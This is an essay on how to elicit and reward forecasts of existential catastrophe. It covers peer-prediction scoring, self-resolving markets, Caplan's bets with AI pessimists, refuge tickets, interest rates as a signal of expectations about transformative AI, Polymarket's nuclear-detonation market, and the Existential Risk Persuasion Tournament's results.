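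A reviewer who likes a paper should think that it has a 50% chance of being good. If reviewers like 40% of good papers and 10% of bad ones, the chance that another reviewer will like it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25%. If the first reviewer dislikes the paper, the same calculation gives about 14%. The organiser converts "publish" into a forecast of 25% and "reject" into a forecast of 14%, and scores the forecast against the second reviewer's answer. When the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who likes the paper has an expected Brier penalty of 0.188 for answering "publish" and 0.199 for answering "reject".

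But the reviewers can do better by all rejecting everything. Each would then receive a guaranteed penalty of (1/7)², or 0.020, compared with an average of 0.133 when everyone is honest. Similarly, if forecasters answer "yes" or "no" to whether extinction risk is above 1%, they may all earn more by always saying "no". They don't need to communicate if "no" is the obvious choice.

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Participants received simple private signals, reported on them over many rounds, and could see what each combination of reports would earn. According to Lehmann, they quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. People who received a fixed payment reported their signals more truthfully than those paid through peer prediction.

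The game favoured the fixed payment because coordination was unusually easy and telling the truth required no research. In a more realistic setting, *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online opinion platform and found that the two could perform similarly. A single question about extinction would give forecasters fewer chances to learn to coordinate than Gao and colleagues' game. But if an organiser asked about many risks or repeated the tournament every year, forecasters could learn from earlier results.

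Newer schemes try to make agreement on an obvious answer unprofitable. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, pays each participant according to how much their answer improves an expert's prediction of someone else's answer:

payment = ln P(other answer, given own answer) − ln P(other answer).

If the expert already expects everyone to say "no", another "no" doesn't improve the prediction and earns nothing. The paper proves that honest answers are an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the experts know how the participants' answers relate to one another. That relationship would be hard to learn when the answers are opinions on a few unprecedented risks.

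Another approach, the peer truth serum, divides the reward for matching answers by how common the answer is, so agreeing on a rare answer earns more. Suppose that 10% of forecasters privately conclude that a risk is high, so a match on "high" earns 10 points and a match on "low" earns 1.11. If two forecasters both conclude "high" 5% of the time and both conclude "low" 85% of the time, honesty earns 1.44 points on average. Always saying "high" earns only 1 point on average, but it doubles the chance of winning 10 points from 5% to 10%.

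When forecasters are scored against each other, one who needs a high score to win a ranking may prefer to exaggerate. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) proves that this scoring method is generally vulnerable to misreporting when people care about something other than their average score. Prizes for the highest scores would encourage the same gambling that occurs in ordinary forecasting contests.

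### Experts who hide what they know

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects to be scored against a typical person's answer will say Florida, despite knowing the right answer and even though the question is easy to research.

People may also agree more about superficial features than about important ones. In one of Kong and Schoenebeck's examples, each student grading an essay has a 90% chance of judging its writing style correctly, but only a 70% chance of judging its overall quality correctly. Two students therefore agree about the style 82% of the time and about the quality 58% of the time. If they are paid for agreeing, they earn more by judging the style and ignoring the quality. Likewise, forecasters of extinction may agree more if they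 look up a famous estimate than if they spend months on independent research.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking experts for their own answers and for their predictions of what less informed people will say. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, an expert could say "Maine" and correctly predict that most people would say "Florida". The organiser pays more for the deeper information. This relies on experts knowing what non-experts believe, which is plausible for geography. In a dispute about extinction, each side may think it understands the other's position and that the other is missing something, so the organiser can't easily tell which group has the deeper knowledge.

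### Markets that settle on their own prices

An ordinary prediction market pays traders according to whether an event happens. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, point out that this doesn't work for events in the distant future or for questions about what would have happened under a different policy. A self-resolving market instead closes early and pays according to its own final price. If a contract on extinction closes at four cents, holders receive four cents per contract.

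Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) compared a self-resolving market with an ordinary one in a follow-up experiment. Participants traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Each saw their own random draws from the urn and the changing market price. The self-resolving market closed at a random time so nobody could plan a last-minute trade. It was as accurate as the ordinary market.

Lehmann, who describes the experiment, doubts how far the result generalizes. The experiment lasted about ten minutes, and many participants failed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed which kind of market they were in. A smaller 2012 experiment with 78 people found that three self-settling designs performed slightly worse than an ordinary market, but none of the three did better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

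The traders also received fresh evidence from the urn throughout. Traders in a market about extinction would have much less evidence, and one who wanted the price to fall could push it down and profit if others followed. Someone who corrects the price in an ordinary market can expect to profit once the outcome is known, but in a self-resolving market they profit only if later traders agree with the correction.

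Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market to reduce this problem. Forecasters report one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The organiser then scores nearly everyone against the final report, m, using the formula

reward = m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r).

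This is the logarithmic score with the final report, m, in place of the outcome, and the best report is again the expected value of m. But the last forecaster has seen everyone else's report and knows more than they did. If a forecaster could predict that better-informed people would on average give a higher number, she should already have raised her own. Her expectation of the final report should therefore equal her own belief. For example, someone who puts the probability at 5% might see a one-third chance that new evidence will raise the final report to 14% and a two-thirds chance that it will lower the report to 0.5%, which still averages 5%.

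This solves part of the problem with private information. In the earlier example, a forecaster combined a published 1% with her own research to reach 3%, but expected the other team to say 2% because it hadn't seen her research. In the sequential market, later forecasters can work out from her report of 3% that her research pointed to 5%, and take that into account, so she can expect the final report to be 3% on average.

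The argument requires later forecasters to trust her and to know how she reached her number. If they dismiss her 3% as eccentric and return to 1%, she would have earned more by reporting 1%. Srinivasan and colleagues' design also can't pay the last few people according to the forecasts of better-informed successors, because they have none. And if everyone expects the others to leave the price at 1%, each does best to leave it there too.

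Astral Codex Ten discusses a chain of markets in which people today bet on the price in five years, people then bet on the price five years after that, and the last market settles on the actual event. Traders can collect their winnings every five years. The chain doesn't work for extinction, because traders in the last market would have no use for a contract that pays only after humanity dies out. They would price it at nearly zero, and traders in every earlier market would predict that price.

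### Experiments with peer betting

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran the most direct recent test of these incentives in their 2025 experiments, which Lehmann reviews. They used peer betting, in which people earn money by betting on other people's answers. Participants had to identify which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen. They could guess at any time, or first do an unpaid task to see a marble from the chosen box.

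People who bet on the true answer did the most extra tasks, those who bet on other people's answers did fewer, and those who received a flat fee did the fewest. Participants who worked harder were more accurate. The experimenters explained all the payments without suggesting that honesty was the best strategy, so the result is better evidence of how the incentives themselves affect people than most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum.

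In a second experiment, peer betting increased the number of people who admitted to breaking safety rules on infectious disease by 10%. This suggests that it can overcome some embarrassment about giving an unpopular answer. But participants also said they understood the task less well. A closely related method, the Bayesian market, pays people who say "yes" according to how many others also say "yes". In a separate 2025 study, it didn't make answers more truthful than simply asking.

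A Bayesian market can handle only yes-or-no answers. To find out someone's probability, an organiser would have to ask whether it is at least 1%, at least 2% and so on, which Lehmann considers impractical. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods for practical use, and that they need to outperform simply asking people without paying them.

### Errors that everyone shares

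Paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts can't correct a mistake they all make. If they all underestimate the risk of extinction because they hope humanity will survive, they will agree with each other and earn high scores. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They recommend trusting intersubjective scores only when these reduce random variation or bias, or help predict facts that researchers can check.

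Choice-matching, a method from 2019, is meant to link an uncheckable question to a checkable one. An organiser might ask people whether extinction by 2100 is likely and also ask for a forecast about 2030. Each person's reward depends partly on their own accuracy about 2030 and partly on the 2030 accuracy of others who gave the same answer about 2100. If people who worry about extinction also expect different events by 2030, they will want to give the same answer about 2100 as the people whose short-term forecasts they trust. But experts and superforecasters in the XPT often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction. Someone who expects both groups to be equally accurate about 2030 has no financial reason to answer honestly about 2100.

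Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking forecasters both how likely they think each distant event is and what they expect the other team to say. The organiser can score the second answer almost immediately. A forecaster who believes 5% but expects the other team to say 1% can report both numbers, so the organiser can see the disagreement that reciprocal scoring alone would hide. The reward for predicting the other team's answer doesn't encourage the forecaster to report the 5% honestly, but it no longer gives them a reason to report 1% instead. The XPT's organisers later used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions.

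## Bets that pay before the catastrophe

The price of a prediction-market contract on human extinction can't be read as a probability, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning "yes" contract. For other events, people usually read a price of 20 cents on a contract that pays $1 if the event happens as a probability of 20%. But even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% has no reason to buy a "yes" contract at any price, except to resell it. Sellers keep the buyers' money if humanity survives and lose nothing they could have used if it doesn't, so they should undercut one another until the price is close to zero, as the state-weight formula predicts.

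Some market rules would stop trade. Suppose a contract runs for ten years, the market holds sellers' stakes without interest, and savings elsewhere earn 3% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth 74 cents today, so a seller needs at least 26 cents from the buyer to break even. No buyer should pay that, whatever either of them believes about extinction. People might still buy hoping that the price will rise before the end, but they would be predicting other traders' fears, as in a self-resolving market.

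A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, also concluded that nothing could be learned from such prices. Another replied that someone who expects the world to survive could get around this by lending money now and asking for repayment with interest after the supposed end.

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will kill everyone. Caplan announced the bet in January 2017, just after he paid Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030.

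Yudkowsky drafted the full terms, which appear in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so a permanent tyranny or a ruined civilisation would count as survival. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies first, and if Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir owes the money as long as the inheritance exceeds $200. Caplan says he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect whatever the cause was. The bet's payoff therefore depends on the total risk of extinction, although its terms mention only AI.

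Suppose a pessimist receives x now and must repay y after T years if humanity survives. Let i be the annual interest rate, after inflation, at which she is willing to exchange money now for money later in a world that survives. At the repayment date, having had x at the start is worth x(1 + i)ᵀ to her. If she believes that extinction has probability q, she expects to repay (1 − q)y on average. She gains from the bet when

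x(1 + i)ᵀ > (1 − q)y,

which is the same as

q > 1 − x(1 + i)ᵀ / y.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For a bet of $100 now against $200 after 13 years, it is about 27% at 3% interest (1 − 1.469/2) and about 6% at 5% interest (1 − 1.886/2).

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Caplan doubles his money in less than four years, compared with 13 in the first bet, so the pessimist needs a stronger belief in catastrophe to break even. The table treats the second bet as lasting exactly four years.

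| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even probability, 13-year bet | Break-even probability, 4-year bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | below zero | 27% |

A pessimist who accepts a bet reveals only a lower limit on how likely they think the catastrophe is. To find their actual estimate, an optimist would have to keep raising the repayment until the pessimist refused. At 3% interest, someone who puts the risk at 70% should be willing to repay up to about $490 in 2030 for $100 received in 2017.

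Even the lower limit is doubtful, because a bet of this kind is also a loan. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at 3% would owe $147 after 13 years instead of $200, and the bank couldn't collect after extinction either. If she had $100 in savings, she could spend it and be $147 poorer in 2030. Caplan's terms make financial sense only for someone without savings or cheap credit. But someone who could otherwise borrow only at 10% would gain from them even if she thought extinction was impossible, because she would owe $345 on a 10% loan.

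Caplan's side of the bet is equally weak evidence of his beliefs. He describes the first bet as mainly a wager that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. If he had invested the $100 instead, extinction would have wiped out the investment too. At a market rate of 3%, someone who thought extinction had a 50% chance but planned to save the money anyway should also have taken Caplan's side.

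The optimist also has to worry about default. Caplan would do better to invest his money at 3% interest if there is more than a 27% chance that Yudkowsky, if he survives, won't pay. The risk of default also distorts the pessimist's decision. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 10%, but thinks she has a 20% chance of escaping the debt if she survives, expects to repay $144 on average and so should accept. Larger stakes would test belief more seriously, but they would also make default more tempting and require more trust or collateral. Requiring $200 as collateral would defeat the purpose of paying the pessimist up front, because she would have less to spend before the end.

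The pessimist benefits from the bet only if she spends the money before the world ends. If she keeps the $100 in a bank to help pay the debt, she gains nothing if the world ends and loses money if it doesn't. Caplan remarks that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and argues that anyone who took the view seriously would do so. This inference is too strong, because someone who puts extinction at 50% still expects an even chance of living with the debt, lenders limit how much a person can borrow, and many people wouldn't enjoy a spending spree while expecting to die. A pessimist might also prefer to spend the money on reducing the risk. Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan's announcement to mention a motive of that sort, which was that Caplan had never lost a public bet and Yudkowsky wanted someone with that record betting on survival.

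### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson proposed trading tickets to a refuge, which would keep their value until very close to a catastrophe. *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. It houses forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and opens every six months for supplies and new residents. Each ticket gives its owner an amateur's place for a particular period. The organisers auction tickets years in advance and people then trade them, so a trader who correctly foresees danger can profit by selling before anything happens.

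Ticket prices would also change with interest rates, wealth and the local economy. In Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with an equally spartan resort above ground that offers little protection. The number of resort tickets that people will trade for one refuge ticket indicates the danger. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, or less than $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the whole scheme's cost, so someone would have to subsidise it for the information and the extra chance of human survival.

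The price ratio doesn't translate directly into a probability. Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500, a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of striking that week, and the refuge would raise a guest's chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. If she values her survival at $10 million, the protection is worth another $500 to her, and the refuge ticket costs twice as much as the resort ticket. But the ratio would be the same if the disaster were ten times as likely and the refuge a tenth as effective. The price of a refuge ticket would also rise if people expected a nuclear war that most of humanity would survive, and it wouldn't rise because of a threat that would kill everyone inside the refuge, as a misaligned superintelligence might.

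Comparing prices could be more useful than looking at their level. Hanson suggests tickets that are valid only if a certain event happens first, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia, or the start of a climate engineering programme. If traders gave fewer resort tickets for a refuge ticket when both depended on the programme going ahead, this would suggest they expected it to make the world safer. But governments might adopt the programme only after learning that the climate was worse than they had thought, and prices would then reflect that news as well as the programme's effects.

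Readers of both posts objected that a ticket holder might never reach the refuge, or that the authorities would confiscate tickets in a crisis. Hanson proposes solving the first problem by selling several tickets for each place, in order of priority. On the second, he argues that prices are still useful if there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets, and that policy comparisons remain sound unless the policy itself changes that chance. Nuclear policy could easily change it, since a government preparing for war might want the shelters for itself.

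### What interest rates might reveal

Bond markets already make a version of Caplan's bet on an enormous scale. A bondholder gives up money now and collects later only if there is a later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected AI to cause extinction would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Investors who expected AI to make everyone rich would do the same, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person. The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

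r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including their chance of dying, g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the extreme example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year. A $10 loan at zero interest would cost that person only $5 on average, so they would want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100%. The break-even formula for Caplan's bet gives the same answer.

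The post also estimates how particular AI forecasts would affect interest rates. In its model, transformative AI, defined as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, has a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, it has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30%. The resulting 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and his colleagues concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

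The model is much less informative about extinction. Raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because abundance and extinction have nearly the same effect on saving. Interest rates also respond too weakly to distinguish between the probabilities that forecasters disagree about. An annual extinction risk of h raises the break-even rate on a loan by roughly h. If the XPT experts' 6% by 2100 is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, it adds about 0.08 percentage points to real rates, and the superforecasters' 1% adds about 0.01. The American 30-year real rate rose by about two percentage points during 2022, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with AI.

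The evidence that expected growth affects interest rates is better than the evidence that expected extinction does. Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth, and they found similar results using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. For extinction, they had to rely on how individuals respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But someone with a fatal disease can still save in order to leave money to others. Expected extinction would remove that reason too, so it could have a stronger effect on saving if people believed in it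 firmly enough to act.

Disasters with survivors may have the opposite effect and lower interest rates, because people who expect to live through hard times have a reason to save. If investors feared both nuclear war and extinction, interest rates might therefore change little.

A trader who thinks the market underestimates the risk also can't always correct it. Betting that rates will rise pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. If AI killed everyone overnight, the trader would be no better off than the holder of a "yes" contract on extinction. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that borrowing avoids the problem, since the borrower has the money from the start. But private borrowers face the same credit limits as Caplan's opponents.

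Economists also dispute whether good news about AI would raise rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth isn't a single thing. If the future will offer goods that no one can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people have a reason to save for them. Caleb Maresca's models give opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), competition for wealth before AI arrives pushes one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ and the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

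Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields moved around major AI model releases. The latest version covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average fall would mean that investors either lowered their annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points or came to expect slower consumption growth. It would be odd if faster AI progress made people think extinction less likely.

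As a partial test of whether beliefs about extinction had lowered yields, Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that pay on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio moved, so something else must have affected prices, although beliefs about extinction could also have contributed. Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields fell because faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of models whose weights companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

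Real rates have since climbed. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms and far below what imminent transformative AI would imply. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, put it at 3.19% by November 23, about twice its level at the end of 2022. Anyone who followed the forum post's suggestion to bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds would have done well.

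That profit doesn't show that investors have come to fear extinction or expect abundance. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes November's rise to expectations that the Federal Reserve will raise its interest rate to slow inflation. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) points to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. The companies' borrowing suggests confidence in AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on investment in 2025, were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But a firm's investment reflects only what it expects to earn if its customers survive.

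### Real-money markets on nuclear weapons

Ordinary contracts can pay out after disasters that leave survivors and working banks. Polymarket, a prediction market that uses cryptocurrency, ran one on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by March 31, by June 30 or before the end of 2026. Few people traded it until the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation* reports that daily trading rose from $10,000 the day before the attack to almost $244,000 the following Tuesday. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported on March 4 that Polymarket had advertised a 22% chance of a detonation in 2026, then deleted the post and, after a public outcry, removed the market.

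The contract covered any nuclear detonation, including a test or an accident (TAG24, *Polymarket takes down shocking bet on nuclear detonation after widespread condemnation*, 2026), so the 22% was not a forecast of nuclear war. Traders could expect to enjoy their winnings after a test but perhaps not after a war, so a given chance of a test raises the price more than the same chance of a war. Suppose a trader thinks that a test has a 4% chance and a war 1%, and that money would be worth a tenth as much to her after a war. A contract that pays $1 is then worth about 4.1 cents to her instead of 5 cents, and 4 cents of that comes from the possible test.

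Earlier prices were also high. According to Parameter, a 2023 version of the market peaked at 19% and a 2025 version hovered around 12%, and there was no detonation in either year. This is weak evidence that the prices were too high, because if both figures had been correct, there would still have been a 71% chance of two years without a detonation.

Critics worried more about what the market might encourage. The journalist David Sirota warned that officials with a say in military decisions could bet on them, which would break the assumption that forecasters can't affect the event. Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* (2026) cites a *New York Times* analysis which found that, on the day before the strikes on Iran, people placed more than 300 bets of at least $1,000 on an attack by the next day. At least 16 of the accounts that bet that day made over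 $100,000. Inside information can make a price more accurate, but an insider who can profit from a strike also has a reason to want one. The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* (2026) quotes the analyst Dustin Gouker, who said that a market with few traders can send false signals. Polymarket defended its war markets as a source of unbiased forecasts for people caught up in a crisis. Rogelberg's *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* (2026) reports that a month later Polymarket withdrew another war market, on American pilots shot down in Iran, and apologised for it.

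Survivors may also disagree about who won. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026, traders betting on a peace deal with Iran argued over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. A contract on existential catastrophe would also depend on permanence, because a collapse of civilisation counts as one only if people never recover. Traders who survived the collapse would not live long enough to confirm that.

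## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most published estimates of extinction risk come from asking people for a number, because we can learn so little about extinction from bets and market prices. The largest tournament to do this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

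The experts weren't a random sample. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told 80,000 Hours that about 500 people applied and that research assistants judged who counted as an expert. According to the report, as quoted in a reader's comment under the institute's announcement, 42% of the experts but 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom prioritize existential risk. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong. If all these people had participated, the two groups' forecasts would probably have differed even more.

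The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts privately.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other and revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments, and its members could make final changes.

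Every participant answered the main questions about existential risk, which had deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades, so it's unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe.

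### What the organisers paid for

Participants earned nothing for their own estimates on long-run questions, such as extinction by 2100. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in each field would say on these questions, and the institute rewarded those predictions using reciprocal scoring. For short-run questions, Karger told 80,000 Hours that the institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses, to be paid in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. The institute also gave cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted the most useful.

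A post by Hadshar and the institute describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized", which can mislead readers. On these questions, participants were rewarded for predicting other people's answers, but the headline figures are the participants' own answers.

In the recruitment notice *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock's team advertised total pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, so someone who worked the minimum hours and received the lowest payment would earn $42 to $56 an hour. The team also offered ten prizes of $2,000 to people who filled in the application survey, with better chances for those who answered certain forecasting questions accurately.

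As Karger describes it, the tournament offered everyone the same payments and did not randomly assign any group a different reward for the extinction questions. The results therefore don't directly measure how much an outcome-based reward would have changed the answers.

### The estimates

The table shows the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. The experts' figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

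| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

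Using the experts' forecasts instead of the superforecasters' can reverse a policy conclusion. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asks whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from new biological dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of his model, faster science is harmful under the experts' forecasts if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current social welfare, a threshold that is vastly higher under the superforecasters' forecasts.

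### Few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

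Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change. Its statistical significance depends on treating the forecasts as independent, but participants had been talking to each other and reading the same news. Many also dropped out, including 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters according to a commenter on the institute's announcement. Karger thinks the dropouts matter more for measuring persuasion than for the final medians, because the people who stayed changed their forecasts so little.

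The prizes rewarded participants for persuading others but not for changing their own minds about 2100. In the tournament's journal article, Karger and colleagues argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners. It makes more sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they risked less embarrassment. In support, the article reports that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

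On this account, the lack of a future score can distort what people believe as well as what they report. This distortion could affect either side, since a sceptic also faces little penalty for being wrong about 2100.

### People who predicted others well gave lower estimates

Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar and the institute compare the best fifth of each group with the whole group.

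| Group | Median for AI extinction by 2100, whole group | Median, best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people, so their median could easily have been different. Hadshar and the institute say there is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also make better short-range forecasts, but they don't know whether this extends to forecasts for 2100. If it does, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

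Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Familiarity may explain part of this difference, since superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

Another explanation is that people assume others think as they do. Karger and colleagues report that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Suppose the median forecast is 3% and everyone's guess of it lies a quarter of the way from 3% to their own forecast. Someone who believes 20% will guess 7.25% and miss by 4.25 percentage points. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess about 2.3% and miss by about 0.7 points. The second person gets the better reciprocal score whatever the real risk is, because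 a forecast can be much further above a low median than below it.

### The charge that incentives lowered the figures

Alexander considered his readers' suspicion that incentives had lowered the superforecasters' estimates, and also asked whether experts might have been seeking prestige. He gave three reasons to doubt that incentives explain the results.

He pointed out that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuading teammates, forecasting intermediate events and guessing what others would say. Karger's account strengthens this point. The state-weight formula describes how a reward affects the report it depends on, but a participant's own estimate for 2100 earned no reward. Someone who cared only about money could have entered 0%, 1% or 50% and earned the same amount. Participants' own forecasts did help to set the medians they were predicting, but one person among dozens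 can barely move a median.

Removing the payment doesn't remove every reason to misreport. Superforecasters earned their title through accuracy scores and may have kept habits that helped them in scored tournaments. They may also care how they will look in a few decades, when people will be able to judge their extinction forecasts only if extinction hasn't happened.

Alexander answered such worries by saying that the tournament mostly asked people with good records for their honest impressions, and that at some point one has to trust them. A good record shows that someone can forecast well when scored against the outcome, but it is weaker evidence that they will report honestly when there is no score. In the 2020 study of pandemic policies, the forecasters who admitted misreporting estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. A gap that size would turn a belief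 of 1% into a report of 0.85% or 1.15%, which is tiny compared with a sixfold disagreement. But those forecasters were predicting deaths within months, and the estimate depends on their noticing and admitting their own misreporting.

Alexander also argued that the probabilities were too low to be worth manipulating. Suppose an observer thinks 0.38% and 3% are equally credible forecasts of AI extinction by 2100. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the observer should raise the credibility of the lower forecast only from 50% to 50.7%. A superforecaster who lowered an estimate from 3% to 0.38% would therefore gain almost no reputation, at least among people who can do this calculation. By the same arithmetic, a participant who lowered an estimate to please teammates or avoid sounding alarmist would have lost almost no reputation.

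A comparison with Metaculus also suggests that incentives weren't the main influence. According to Alexander, Metaculus users in the summer of 2022 put the chance of a similarly defined catastrophe at 30%, while the XPT's superforecasters put it at 9%. Metaculus users earn points according to outcomes, so they had more reason than the XPT's participants to lower their estimates, yet their estimate was higher. Alexander guesses that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. If so, the choice of forecasters affected the estimates more than the scoring did.

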